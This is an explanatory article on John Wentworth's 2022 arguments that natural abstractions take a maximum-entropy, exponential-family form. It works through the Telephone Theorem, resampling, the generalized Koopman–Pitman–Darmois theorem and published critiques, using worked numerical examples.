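# John Wentworth's 2022 arguments that natural abstractions take maximum-entropy form

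## The conjecture and the ideas it rests on

A natural abstraction is a small summary of a system that one would expect many different minds to learn and use. A standard example is the temperature of a gas, which summarizes the motions of all its molecules. The term comes from John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what people want. On 18 May 2022, Wentworth posted "Maxent and Abstractions: Current Best Arguments" on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where alignment researchers publish work in progress. There he conjectured that natural abstractions have a particular mathematical form. Once an observer knows the high-level summary of a system, the remaining uncertainty about its details should usually follow a maximum-entropy (maxent) distribution, the most uncertain distribution that still fits certain known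 averages.

Wentworth wrote the post as a technical reference for people who wanted to work directly on the mathematics, and assumed they had read at least four earlier posts. He offered two arguments, both of which he called partial, and said he did not yet have a fully satisfying general one. One argument follows information as it passes through many layers of a system. The other resamples the system's variables one at a time and then applies a theorem about summaries of data. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) reported in *Natural Abstractions* that a proof he had been counting on later failed. By the time Wentworth and Lorell (2025) wrote *Natural Latents*, his research had moved to a different formal definition.

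### The natural abstraction hypothesis

When many balls bounce elastically in a closed box, each collision magnifies any small error in an observer's estimate of their positions and speeds, so the observer soon has no idea where any of them is. Only the number of balls, the volume of the box and the total energy remain predictable, because they stay constant. Similarly, a litre of air holds more than 10^22 molecules, but if the amount of gas and the volume are fixed, its temperature today provides nearly all the information that its current state can give about its state tomorrow. Any mind that wants to predict the gas therefore has reason to track its temperature.

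The natural abstraction hypothesis extends this to the world at large. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) split it into three claims: that for most physical systems, a short summary holds all the information that is relevant far away, that these summaries are the concepts people use every day, and that many kinds of minds will arrive at roughly the same concepts.

Alignment researchers care about the conjecture because human values concern trees, cars and other people, and hardly anyone has preferences about quantum states. If AI systems learn roughly the concepts that people have, their designers may be able to find those concepts inside a neural network and specify goals in terms of them. Chan, Lang and Jenner argue that if the systems learn alien concepts, designers may have to put more effort into making them use human ones. The evidence they collect on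 whether neural networks converge on similar representations is mixed. Different image-recognition networks often develop similar circuits, but networks that learned a group-theory task developed different representations even when they had the same architecture and saw the data in the same order.

The maxent conjecture is narrower than the natural abstraction hypothesis. It concerns the form of the relation between a summary and the details beneath it, and would make sense even if no two minds agreed on a concept. Five days after the post, AXRP published an interview with Wentworth by Daniel Filan, *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. Asked which agents would share the abstractions, Wentworth replied that his mathematics did not yet address the question.

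### Maximum entropy from one known average

Entropy measures how uncertain a probability distribution is. For a system with finitely many states x, which have probabilities p(x), it is

H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x).

A distribution with all its weight on one state has zero entropy, and the uniform distribution has the highest entropy. Suppose an observer knows only that some function f of the system's state, such as its energy, has the average value c. Such a function is called a feature. Many distributions share that average, and the principle of maximum entropy is to choose the one with the highest entropy. Shalizi (2006), in *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)*, traces the method to nineteenth-century statistical mechanics, where Gibbs used it as a convenient way to calculate. In the 1950s the physicist E. T. Jaynes made it a general rule of inference.

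Nishihara (2013), in *Exponential Families and Maximum Entropy*, finds the chosen distribution in a few lines. Attach a multiplier λ₀ to the requirement that the probabilities sum to one and a multiplier λ to the requirement on the average. Then look for the point at which small changes in the p(x) no longer alter

−Σ p(x) ln p(x) + λ₀(Σ p(x) − 1) + λ(Σ p(x) f(x) − c).

Differentiating with respect to one p(x) gives −ln p(x) − 1 + λ₀ + λ f(x) = 0, and so

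p(x) = (1/Z) exp(λ f(x)),

where the normalizer Z = Σ exp(λ f(x)) makes the probabilities add up to one. Distributions of this shape form an exponential family. The number λ is a Lagrange multiplier, and it sets how strongly the feature tilts the distribution. At λ = 0 the feature has no influence, a positive λ favours states with high f, and a negative λ favours states with low f. The observer cannot pick it freely, since only one value of λ gives f the average c (unless f is the same in every state).

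A zero derivative does not by itself prove a maximum. The University of Michigan course note *Entropy maximization and exponential families* completes the proof. Call the solution m. Its logarithm is λ f(x) minus a constant, so the average of that logarithm is the same under every distribution p that satisfies the constraint. Therefore H(p) = H(m) − KL(p‖m), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far p departs from m. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when p and m are the same, so every other distribution that satisfies the constraint has lower entropy than m.

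Observers often start with a prior distribution q(x) that favours some states. They then maximize the relative entropy, −Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)), and the same steps lead to p(x) = (1/Z) q(x) exp(λ f(x)). Wentworth uses this version, which he thinks is almost always the right one.

### A hundred two-state particles

One example is a system of 100 non-interacting particles, each either at rest with energy 0 or excited with energy 1. The observer knows only that the mean energy is 0.3 per particle, so the expected total is 30. The feature is the total energy, Σ x_i, where x_i is the energy of particle i. The prior gives all 2^100 configurations equal weight.

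The maxent distribution is exp(λ Σ x_i)/Z. The exponential of a sum is a product, so this expression splits into 100 identical factors, and each particle is excited with probability e^λ/(1 + e^λ). Setting that equal to 0.3 gives e^λ = 3/7, so λ = ln(3/7) ≈ −0.85. Each additional excited particle multiplies the probability of a configuration by 3/7.

A complete table of this distribution would have about 10^30 entries, but a single multiplier and a rule for adding up energies are enough to compute them all. The observer is still very uncertain, since the entropy drops only from 100 bits to about 88. The constraint fixes only the average total energy, so the total itself fluctuates, typically by four or five units, and equals exactly 30 only about 9 percent of the time.

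In statistical mechanics, the same calculation yields the Boltzmann distribution. *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* (Millidge, 2021) works this out for a system with known average energy. With this sign convention, the multiplier on energy is minus one divided by the temperature, so the particles have a temperature of about 1.18 in suitable units. The mean energy determines the temperature and the multiplier, and either of these determines the mean energy.

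### The conjecture in full

Wentworth wants the same picture for systems whose parts do interact. He describes such a system with a Bayes net, a model in which each variable depends directly only on its parents in a directed graph. If the particles stand in a row and the state of each depends directly only on its left-hand neighbour, then particle 49 is the parent of particle 50. Particle 50 is also a Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables on one side of it independent of those on the other. An observer who knows the state of particle 50 can learn nothing more about particles 51 to 100 from particles 1 to 49. Wentworth's theory uses these blankets to define distance, so that two parts of a system are far apart when a long series of nested blankets lies between them.

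The conjecture is that, in most real-world cases,

P[X_L|X_H] = (1/Z) P[X_L] exp(λ(X_H) · Σ f_i(X_Li, X_Lpa(i))).

The symbols have these meanings:

- X_L is the low-level state, X_Li is its i-th variable, and X_Lpa(i) stands for the parents of that variable in the Bayes net.
- X_H is the high-level summary, the natural abstraction itself.
- P[X_L] is the distribution of the details before anyone learns the summary, and it plays the part of the prior.
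- f_i is a function of one variable and its parents. It may return several numbers, in which case λ has equally many components and the dot means that one multiplies matching components and adds the results.
- λ(X_H) is the set of Lagrange multipliers, which depend on the summary alone.
- Z is the normalizer, which also changes with X_H.

This is the maximum-entropy distribution, relative to the prior, under the constraint that the expected value of Σ f_i given X_H equals some function μ(X_H).

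The prior matters a great deal. Suppose the 100 particles are locked together, so that either all are excited or none is, with even prior odds. If the expected energy is again 0.3 per particle, the odds shift to 30:70, which corresponds to a multiplier of about −0.0085, and the particles stay locked. Maximizing entropy without the prior would make them independent.

The formula combines three claims that could fail separately. One is that the distribution is exponential. For a single value of X_H this would be trivial because, as Shalizi points out, one can present any distribution as a maxent distribution by constraining the average of its own logarithm. The claim is substantive because the same few features must work for every value of X_H while only the multipliers change, just as the same energy function applies to a gas at 300 kelvin and at 400.

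Another claim is that the features are sums of local terms. In the row of particles, the number of excited particles is such a sum, and so is the number of neighbouring pairs whose states differ. Whether the number of excited particles is odd or even is not such a sum, because each particle's contribution depends on all the others. This locality matters for an interacting system because P[X_L] is already a product of local factors, and a sum of local terms in the exponent keeps the distribution given the summary in that form, apart from Z.

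Finally, the high-level variables are equivalent to the multipliers, meaning that each determines the other. This excludes summaries that include irrelevant information. If X_H recorded the colour of the box as well as the temperature of the gas, and the colour had no bearing on the molecules, two summaries that differed only in colour would have the same multipliers, so the multipliers would not determine X_H.

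Millidge had made a similar proposal a year earlier, but he defines the maxent distribution as what an abstraction implies about a system. He measures how "leaky" the abstraction is by comparing the answers to chosen questions under this distribution with the true answers. Wentworth's conjecture is about the true distribution, so a mismatch that Millidge would record as a leak would be evidence against the conjecture. Wentworth had two hints in its favour when he wrote: many distributions in statistical mechanics have this form, and his own generalization of a classical theorem in statistics seemed to support it.

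### What its truth would buy

A reader asked under the post what anyone would gain if Wentworth was right. Wentworth answered that it would become much easier to compute abstractions and to compute with them. He had explained why in 2021, in a discussion of an earlier post: if the distributions are exponential, a program can store an abstraction as feature functions and multipliers instead of whole distributions.

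For 100 two-state variables, an unrestricted table needs about 10^30 numbers for every value of the summary. If each variable has at most two parents, each local term f_i has at most eight possible inputs, so a one-dimensional feature takes at most 800 numbers, stored once, plus a single multiplier for each value of the summary. The prior needs storage too, but the Bayes net keeps it to a similar size. Calculation can still be slow, because the normalizer Z is a sum over all 2^100 states. For non-interacting particles, this sum was easy to calculate because it splits into separate factors, but it does not split this way for every network.

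Wentworth also suspected that there was a more fundamental derivation centred on maximum entropy, and that it would lead to stronger and simpler theorems.

### Why the constraints are always averages

On AXRP, Filan remarked that exponential-family distributions are as uncertain as possible given constraints such as the average energy. Wentworth agreed that maximum uncertainty made sense, but found it odd that the constraints are always on the expected value of something, since one can imagine many other kinds. For instance, requiring two halves of a system to be independent does not fix the average of any function. The derivation above depends on this restriction, because an average is linear in the probabilities and so differentiating it leaves the plain term λ f(x). Wentworth mentioned the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, which connects these same distributions with the existence of short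 summaries of data, but he conceded that it was "putting a big ole spotlight on the question" of why the constraints take this form, not really answering it.

Shalizi, who rejects maximum entropy as a general rule of inference, thinks nothing in logic or probability theory motivates the constraint on averages. He thinks the constraint looks plausible because people imagine sharply peaked distributions, where the average is close to the most probable value. But some models of random graphs have two peaks, with the average between them at a value that almost never occurs. The locked particles are an extreme case, since their expected total is 30 but their actual total is always 0 or 100.

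He does explain why constraining averages works in physics. If a very large system has an exactly fixed total energy, and all configurations with that total are equally likely, the probability that a small part is in a given state is proportional to the number of ways the rest of the system can hold the remaining energy. The logarithm of that number is almost linear in the small amount of energy the part takes, so the part follows an exponential distribution. The approximation can be close. If exactly 30 of the 100 particles are excited, two chosen particles are both excited with probability 0.3 × 29/99, or about 0.088, compared with 0.09 under the maxent distribution.

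Here the average stands in for an exact constraint on a larger whole. The explanation needs a quantity that adds up across the parts of a system, which fits the conjecture's sums of local terms well. It helps less with a water bottle or a dog, because nobody has written down the additive quantities that would play the role of energy for them. Wentworth's argument from layers starts instead from the fact that passing information along mixes probability distributions linearly.

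## The argument from information passed through many layers

In the game of Telephone, players whisper a message down a line, and by the end the words have usually changed beyond recognition. *The Telephone Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) applies the same idea to information passing through physical systems. When an observer measures a toaster's temperature from across the kitchen, the information travels through many layers of air, each carrying some information about the one before it. The theorem describes what information survives after very many layers. Wentworth later used it to argue that the observer's remaining uncertainty takes the maximum-entropy form.

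### What survives

Let X be the original message, for instance the state of the toaster, and let M₁, M₂, … be Markov blankets nested around it. Any information about X in an outer blanket must have come through the inner ones, so X → M₁ → M₂ → … is a Markov chain, a sequence in which each variable depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. The layers can also be successive in time. For gas in a closed box, each M_n can be the complete state of the molecules at a later moment.

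The mutual information I(X; M_n) is the average amount by which seeing M_n reduces an observer's entropy about X. It cannot increase from one layer to the next, by the data processing inequality. It also cannot fall below zero, so if it starts out finite, it approaches a limit. After many layers, the information that remains therefore passes from each layer to the next with almost no loss, and the rest has disappeared.

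Suppose the message is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and each player has a 1 percent chance of repeating it wrongly. The first player's version contains 0.92 bits of information about the original, the tenth player's 0.56 bits, and the hundredth player's only 0.013. But if the message is made of words and every player keeps the number of words the same, that number is preserved however many players there are.

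One commenter objected that a listener who misses something can ask to hear it again, so information can vanish and come back. The theorem allows for this, because a blanket has to include every route by which X could affect the outside. If the speaker still remembers the message, that memory is part of the blanket, so the information was never lost.

Wentworth's further claim is that a layer can pass on all its information about X only through a deterministic constraint, an equation

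f_n(M_n) = f_n+1(M_n+1)

that holds with probability 1. The functions may differ between layers. If the air is always cooler than the toaster by a predictable amount, f_n+1 can correct for the difference, and only the unpredictable part counts as noise.

In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis project update* (2021), Wentworth recalled that he had found this condition months earlier but dropped it as a dead end because it seemed to apply only to deterministic relationships. He returned to it when he noticed that mutual information, as it levels off, leads to the same condition in noisy systems. The result excited him mainly for practical reasons, since calculating long-range information directly requires integrals over huge numbers of variables, whereas finding constraints requires solving equations.

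### Lang's proof and his objection

Lang (2023), in *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*, gave an exact version for variables with finitely many values. Call the distribution that an observer assigns to X after seeing M_n the posterior. For any n ≥ 1, these two conditions are equivalent:

- I(X; M_n) = I(X; M_n+1).
- There are functions f_n and f_n+1 such that f_n(M_n) = f_n+1(M_n+1) with probability 1, and an observer who knows only the value of the function has the same posterior as one who sees the whole layer.

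The proof starts with the information lost between the two layers. In a Markov chain, this loss equals I(X; M_n | M_n+1), the information M_n adds about X when M_n+1 is already known. If the loss is zero, then P(X | m_n, m_n+1) = P(X | m_n+1). By the Markov property, P(X | m_n, m_n+1) also equals P(X | m_n). The posteriors at the two layers therefore agree for every pair of messages that can occur together.

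Now let f_n(m_n) be the entire posterior P(X | m_n), and define f_n+1 in the same way. The constraint then holds with probability 1. An observer who learns only that the posterior is p should also believe p, because averaging over all the messages that lead to p gives p. Conversely, if the posteriors agree, M_n adds nothing about X beyond M_n+1, and no information is lost.

The conserved quantity is thus the posterior itself, which is why Lang, in a comment under *The Telephone Theorem*, called the mathematics "pretty tautological". By definition, the posterior is all an observer needs to predict X. The theorem adds only that information cannot keep decreasing forever. Lang did not find the proof trivial, but he suspected that Wentworth wanted to make the stronger claim that quantities such as pressure, volume or the length of a message can replace the posterior. He had no idea how to find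 such quantities in general.

He also noticed that in the theorem, X stays fixed while the observer moves further and further away. Wentworth describes human abstractions as summaries of information that is relevant at a distance. Someone who studies a nearby object to predict many distant things needs a result in which the target moves, and the theorem does not cover that case.

Lang's version covers only exact conservation between two layers, whereas many real chains keep losing a little information. *Natural Abstractions* covers these chains by proving that the posteriors converge in probability to a limit. Soares (2023) complained in *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research* that the theorem still concerns only infinitely many layers. The reasoning behind it does give a weak finite bound. If M₁ contains 10 bits about X, fewer than 100 later layers can lose more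 than 0.1 bits each, but the bound can't be used to identify those layers.

### From mixing to maximum entropy

So far the limiting posterior could have any shape. In *Maxent and Abstractions*, Wentworth argued that it should have the exponential form, and he began with the equation

P[X | M_n+1] = Σ P[X | M_n] P[M_n | M_n+1],

where the sum runs over the possible messages at layer n. An observer at layer n+1 does not know which message came before, and so averages the posteriors that those messages would have produced, weighting each by its probability.

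Wentworth next argues that such mixing cannot lower entropy, so the entropy of the posterior never falls. This is true on average but not for every message. Let X be a coin toss. The first player hears the result half the time and otherwise guesses, and the second player cannot tell a guess from a report. A first player who heard nothing has one bit of entropy, but the second player, on hearing "heads", gives heads a probability of 75 percent and has only 0.81 bits. Averaged over all cases, entropy rises from 0.5 bits to 0.81.

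The average entropy of the posterior equals H(X) − I(X; M_n), so it rises by the same amount that the mutual information falls. This step therefore adds nothing to the Telephone Theorem.

Wentworth then asked what the mixing leaves unchanged. Because the equation is linear in the posteriors, he expected conserved quantities to be linear as well, which makes them expected values:

E[f(X) | M_n] = E[f(X) | M_n+1] with probability 1.

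This bears on the question of why the constraints in maxent distributions are always averages, which Wentworth and Filan had discussed on AXRP. In a comment under *Abstraction As Symmetry and Other Thoughts* (2023), Wentworth described the conserved quantities of a Markov process as eigenvectors with eigenvalue 1, meaning that each step multiplies them by exactly 1. In the game with 1 percent errors, each step multiplies the correlation with the original bit by 0.98, so it shrinks toward zero.

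Linearity is a good reason to look for conserved averages, but it does not exclude other conserved quantities. For example, once the posterior stops changing, its entropy also stops changing, and entropy is not the average of any fixed function of X.

The last step is the least secure. Wentworth expected the entropy of everything except the conserved quantities to keep increasing until the posterior was as uncertain as those quantities allowed. That would give

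P[X | M_n] = (1/Z) P[X] exp(λ(M_n) · f(X)).

Wentworth called the argument hand-wavy. Entropy that never falls on average must level off, but it could do so well below the maximum that a given short list of features allows.

### How many features the argument needs

A short calculation shows how much room this leaves. When the whole posterior has stopped changing, the expected value of every function of X is conserved. Suppose X has K possible states, and give each state its own feature, which equals 1 in that state and 0 in all others. Set the multiplier for state x to

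ln(P[x | M_n] / P[x]).

Multiplying the prior by the exponential of this number gives P[x | M_n] exactly, with Z = 1. (A state that the message rules out needs a multiplier of minus infinity.) Any limiting posterior over finitely many states therefore has the maxent form, given enough features. K − 1 features are always enough, because the probabilities add up to one.

For 100 two-state particles, that means about 10^30 features, as many as there are numbers in the table that the conjecture was supposed to replace. The conjecture requires that a few features be enough, and none of the steps above establishes that.

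Chan, Lang and Jenner make the closest published point in the appendix to their review, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions* (2023), though it concerns the Telephone Theorem rather than the maxent form. They observe that the theorem puts no limit on the size of the summary, and that it holds even in a chain where all information survives forever. They think that writing f_n without saying it is the posterior makes it easy to imagine f_n as small and interpretable.

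Wentworth had encouraged this reading. *Natural Abstractions* quotes his claim that it was "now basically proven" that much lower-dimensional summaries exist for far-away information, although he added that he had not yet dealt with their dimension. The reviewers objected that the low dimension was the whole claim. In his 2023 reply, Wentworth agreed that he had been overexcited. Intuitions from physics had led him to treat deterministic constraints as low-dimensional in practice, which he now thought was arguably not true in general.

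### The copied string

In one of Wentworth's examples, a few features are enough. Someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original of length x, then throws the original away. They cut two new pieces to match each of those, discard the old ones, and continue, so layer n has 2ⁿ strings. Each cut adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ.

The average length at layer n contains everything that the strings reveal about x. Its error has variance σ²/2 from the first round of cutting, σ²/4 from the next, and so on, which adds up to a standard deviation of

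√((2ⁿ − 1)/2ⁿ) · σ.

If σ is 1 millimetre, the error is 0.71 mm after one round, 0.87 mm after two and just under 1 mm from then on, so some information about x survives however long the copying continues. With only one copy per round, the error would reach 10 mm after 100 rounds and keep growing.

The probability that a layer's average exactly equals the next one's is zero. At layer 10 the two typically differ by about 0.02 mm. The difference shrinks with every round, and the constraint becomes exact only in the limit. Chan, Lang and Jenner warn that short accounts of the theorem, including one of Wentworth's own, leave this out and give the impression that only exact constraints can transmit information over long distances.

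To find the posterior, write a for the observed average and v for the variance of its error. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by exp(−(x − a)²/2v). After expanding the square and moving the part without x into the normalizer, one gets

P[x | M_n] = (1/Z) P[x] exp((a/v) x − (1/2v) x²).

For any prior, this is the prior tilted by two features, x and x². The multiplier on x is a/v, so it rises and falls with the average, as the conjecture requires of a high-level variable. The multiplier on x² is −1/(2v), which is the same for every message at a given layer and converges to −1/(2σ²).

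The two features come from the normal errors, not from the many layers. Suppose someone measures the string once, with an error drawn from a Cauchy distribution (a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails), and the reading m is then copied perfectly through every later layer. The summary is a single number, and no information is lost after the first measurement. But the posterior is proportional to P[x]/(1 + ((x − m)/s)²), where s is the width of the error curve. Its logarithm contains a different function of x for each reading, and no finite list of features can produce them all.

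One invented exception does not refute the conjecture, which is about most real-world cases. But the steps from mixing to maximum entropy apply equally to both kinds of error, so they cannot explain why one needs two features and the other needs infinitely many. A low-dimensional summary is not enough either.

Wentworth suspected that constraints which become exact only in the limit always involve averages of independent noise, which tend towards a normal distribution by the central limit theorem. Even if he is right, it does not follow that the features are x and x². In the string example, half of the final variance comes from the first two cuts, and later averaging cannot make their errors normal if they were not already.

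### The computer check and the missing local terms

Wentworth wrote in *Maxent and Abstractions* that the result was easy to verify by computer for small systems, and that this had worked when he tried it. The post does not identify the systems or give their sizes, and it includes no code. There appears to be no later account of the check. *Abstraction As Symmetry and Other Thoughts* cites empirical evidence for the maxent limit but adds no details.

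The missing details matter because K − 1 features fit any posterior over K states, so a successful check would support the conjecture only if the program used far fewer features. Wentworth did not write up some of his other experiments either. Chan, Lang and Jenner quote his summary of two of them: an attempt to compute natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, basically failed, while a related attempt on an image-generating network worked quite well.

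Apart from its lack of rigor, Wentworth thought the argument's main weakness was that it cannot show that the features are sums of local terms. Information in the Telephone Theorem moves in a single direction, from one blanket to the next, and X enters the equations as one undivided variable. If the first layer records only whether the number of excited particles among 100 is odd or even, and every later layer copies that record, then this parity is a single, perfectly conserved feature but not a sum of local terms. To get local terms, Wentworth needed an argument that keeps the particles separate, and he found one in which they are resampled one at a time.

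## The argument from resampling and sufficient statistics

An observer can work out how fast a gear is spinning from the motion of any small patch of its metal. An observer who loses the measurements of one patch can still get the speed from any other, but not the exact vibrations of the atoms in the lost patch. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth proposed that this redundancy makes rotation speed a good abstraction. His second argument for the maxent form combines this idea with his generalization of an old theorem in statistics, which links short summaries to exponential families.

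### What survives resampling

Wentworth made redundancy precise with a procedure called resampling. It starts with a state X⁰ drawn from the distribution P[X]. Each step discards the value of one variable and draws a new one from its distribution given the current values of all the others. This is repeated for a long time, with different variables. Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling and use it to draw samples from complicated distributions. They want the influence of the starting state to fade quickly, but Wentworth defines the abstraction as whatever information about X⁰ the final state X still contains.

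Wentworth's simplest example is a coin toss and a written record of the result. If the record is always correct, either one can be discarded and redrawn from the other without error, so the result survives any number of redraws. If the record has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, each redraw has a 10 percent chance of introducing an error. After ten redraws, the coin and the record together contain about 0.013 bits of information about their starting state.

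In a finite system where every combination of values is possible, however unlikely, resampling eventually erases all information about the starting values. Wentworth therefore considered infinitely large systems, but this raises a new difficulty, because how much information survives depends on the number of resampling steps relative to the size of the system. Suppose a stick of unknown length is measured n times, each time with a random error of about 1 mm. Redrawing the length given the measurements shifts it by about 1/√n mm from their average, and redrawing the measurements given the length shifts their average by a similar amount. After t such steps, the total drift is about √(t/n) mm. With 10,000 measurements, it is about 0.1 mm after 100 steps and 10 mm after a million.

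The length survives if the number of measurements goes to infinity before the number of steps, but is lost if the order is reversed. Wentworth wrote that he would mostly ignore such subtleties, and hoped a mathematician would clean them up. One commenter added that an infinite system might preserve an infinite amount of information, in which case there would be no reason to expect a small summary.

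### Whether the graph survives

The argument also requires the system to keep its local structure once X⁰ is known. Wentworth claimed that if P[X] factors over a graph, then P[X|X⁰] factors over the same graph. For the gear, this would mean that, given the rotation speed, the remaining vibrations of each patch depend directly only on the adjacent patches.

Wentworth's proof sketch uses three facts. After a long time, one more redraw no longer changes the distribution. Each redraw of a variable depends only on its neighbours. And the current state contains everything about X⁰ that could affect the next redraw. Therefore, given X⁰ and its neighbours, each variable is independent of all the others. The Hammersley–Clifford theorem then implies that the distribution given X⁰ is a product of local factors. But that theorem normally assumes that every combination of values has positive probability,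 which fails when resampling conserves a quantity exactly. It also concerns undirected graphs, and Wentworth omitted the extension to Bayes nets because he expected it to add nothing new.

The claim about Bayes nets fails in a system of three variables. Two fair coins control a lamp that is on only if both show heads. In the Bayes net, the coins are the lamp's parents and are independent of each other. If the lamp is off at the start, it never turns on, because whenever one coin shows heads, a redraw of the other must give tails. After many redraws, the three combinations other than two heads are equally likely. Each coin then shows heads with probability 1/3, so independence would give two heads a probability of 1/9, but the actual probability is zero. An undirected graph that joins the coins directly avoids the problem. Chan, Lang and Jenner report in *Natural Abstractions* that Wentworth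 later told them his proof was incorrect.

### The Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem

A sufficient statistic is a summary that keeps all the information in the data about an unknown quantity. For n independent measurements with normal errors, the sample mean and variance are sufficient for estimating the distribution's mean and variance, however large n is. The Koopman–Pitman–Darmois (KPD) theorem identifies the distributions for which such a short summary exists. It comes from 1930s papers by Darmois, Pitman and Koopman, including Koopman's *On distributions admitting a sufficient statistic* (1936).

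Suppose the observations X₁, …, X_n are independent and come from the same distribution with unknown parameters Θ. Under certain conditions, a sufficient statistic whose dimension stays fixed as n grows exists if and only if

P[X|Θ] = (1/Z(Θ)) exp(λ(Θ) · Σ g(X_i)) Π h(X_i).

The summary is Σ g(X_i). For the normal distribution, g(x) = (x, x²). Statisticians discovered exponential families through this property, according to *Laws of thermodynamics for exponential families* (2025).

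The theorem connects a short summary to the exponential form, which the argument from layers did not do. The connection comes from having many separate pieces of data. In the argument from layers, a single reading with a Cauchy error was a one-number summary, but the posterior needed infinitely many features. With n independent Cauchy readings, no summary whose dimension stays fixed as n grows is sufficient.

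### The generalization to Bayes nets

Most physical systems do not consist of independent, identical measurements. In *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois*, Wentworth extended the theorem to continuous variables in a Bayes net. If a D-dimensional summary contains everything that X reveals about Θ, his gKPD theorem gives

P[X|Θ] = (1/Z(Θ)) exp(λ(Θ) · Σ_(i∉E) f_i(X_i, X_pa(i))) × Π_(i∉E) P[X_i|X_pa(i), θ⁰] × Π_(i∈E) P[X_i|X_pa(i), Θ],

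where θ⁰ is an arbitrary reference value of the parameters and E is a set of exception variables, which can depend on Θ in any way at all.

For example, suppose 99 thermometers have normal errors of known size and one, the exception variable, has a Cauchy error. The sum of the 99 normal readings, together with the exception variable's reading, is a two-dimensional summary. Wentworth confirmed to a commenter that the sum over the other variables is generally not sufficient on its own.

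When the variables are independent given Θ, there are at most D exceptions. In a Bayes net, they come in clusters, each made up of a variable, its Markov blanket and the children of the variables in that blanket. If no blanket has more than k variables, there are fewer than k²D exceptions. Wentworth illustrated this with circuits of NAND gates, a type of logic gate from which one can build any computer. Each gate has two inputs, two outputs to other gates, and one further input to each of those gates, so k = 6 and the bound is 36D. With a million gates and a ten-dimensional summary, fewer than 360 variables are exceptions. With 100 gates and a three-dimensional summary, the bound is 108, so every variable could be one. (Real gates are not continuous variables, so the example only shows how the bound depends on the graph.)

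If the variables are independent and identically distributed, the exceptions must have the exponential form too, because swapping an exception with an ordinary variable doesn't change the distribution. This recovers the original theorem and extends it to any finite sample with more observations than the summary has dimensions.

The proof starts from the posterior over Θ, which an observer can compute from any sufficient statistic and therefore from D numbers. Take the logarithm of the odds of each value θ against θ⁰. The normalizer cancels, and subtracting the prior log-odds leaves

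ln(P[X|θ]/P[X|θ⁰]) = Σ ln(P[X_i|X_pa(i), θ]/P[X_i|X_pa(i), θ⁰]).

The right-hand side is a sum because a Bayes net factors the distribution into a product, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. Each term is a vector with one component for every θ, and it depends on one variable and its parents. Yet the sum depends on X only through D numbers. Wentworth calls this an additive summary equation, which he had solved in *The Additive Summary Equation*.

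If all the functions are differentiable, small changes in X can move the total in at most D independent directions. We can choose up to D variables that together cover as many directions as possible, then hold them and their neighbours fixed. This also fixes the directions they cover, and changes to other variables cannot move the total in a new direction, because that would exceed the maximum. The terms that do not involve the fixed variables therefore vary within a space of at most D dimensions, and exponentiating their sum gives the exponential part of the formula. The remaining terms are the exceptions.

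The idea of dimension would be meaningless without differentiability. A commenter pointed out that a function can encode any number of real values in a single real value without losing information, which would seem to make every summary one-dimensional. Wentworth replied that his proof excludes such functions by assuming smoothness. The original treatments by Pitman and Koopman also assumed a differentiable density, according to *A note on sufficient statistics and the exponential family* (1971).

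### Summaries outside the exponential family

The LessWrong essay *KPD is a weak obstruction* argues that observers can have useful sufficient statistics without exponential families. If the order of the data does not matter for a question, one can replace n observations with their sum, the sum of their squares, and so on up to the sum of their nth powers. Keeping only the first few sums saves memory, and nothing in the reasoning requires the observations to be independent. But all n sums together determine the data except for their order, so the shorter summary relies on the assumption that the remaining sums are irrelevant to the question.

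The essay also generalizes maximum entropy. Maximizing relative entropy is the same as minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior, and the essay replaces that divergence with others from a larger class, the f-divergences. With the same known averages, the resulting distribution still depends on the state only through the prior, the features and their multipliers, so the features remain sufficient. But the distribution can follow a power law instead of an exponential. The essay's example is a sheet of graphene made of two carbon isotopes in a known average proportion. Different divergences lead to different predicted mixtures within the hexagonal cells, and neutron scattering might show which prediction is right.

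The author's claim that exponential families cannot contain power laws is too strong. The Pareto distribution with a fixed minimum is both a power law and an exponential family, with ln x as its feature. The new distributions do not contradict gKPD either, because the theorem requires a sparse graph and in these distributions every variable can interact directly with every other. This is because a power of a sum does not generally split into separate factors, as an exponential of a sum does. The essay does show how much the theorem's conclusion depends on sparsity. When a commenter asked which intuitive property of real systems would single out this class of distributions, the author cited the prevalence of power laws and of symmetries weaker than independence.

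Power laws can also arise from a different definition of "sufficient". *Generalized Fisher-Darmois-Koopman-Pitman Theorem and Rao-Blackwell Type Estimators for Power-Law Distributions* (2022) uses alternative likelihood functions that are popular in robust statistics, and finds power-law distributions with a fixed number of sufficient statistics. An observer who updates by Bayes' rule uses the ordinary likelihood, so the original theorem applies.

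### Joining the two results

In the May 2022 post, Wentworth put the initial state X⁰ in the place of the parameters Θ. If F(X) is the information that resampling conserves, then

P[X|X⁰] = (1/Z) P[X] · I[F(X) = F(X⁰)],

where I is 1 if the equation in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The final state follows the original distribution, restricted to states with the same conserved information. F(X) therefore contains everything that X reveals about X⁰, which makes it a sufficient statistic. If it has far fewer dimensions than X, and if P[X|X⁰] factors over the original Bayes net, gKPD gives an exponential form with some exceptions.

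This is not yet the formula in the conjecture, because the factors outside the exponential refer to an arbitrary reference state instead of the prior. Wentworth divided them by the corresponding factors of P[X] and moved the logarithm of the ratio into the exponent, which adds at most one feature. He then assumed, for convenience, that there were no exceptions, and obtained

P[X|X⁰] = (1/Z) P[X] exp(λ(X⁰) · Σ f_i(X_i, X_pa(i))).

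The sum in the exponent is now the conserved summary, so its expected value after resampling must equal its initial value:

E[Σ f_i(X_i, X_pa(i)) | X⁰] = Σ f_i(X⁰_i, X⁰_pa(i)).

This conservation equation also supplies the value of the constraint, which the conjecture had left as an unspecified function of the summary.

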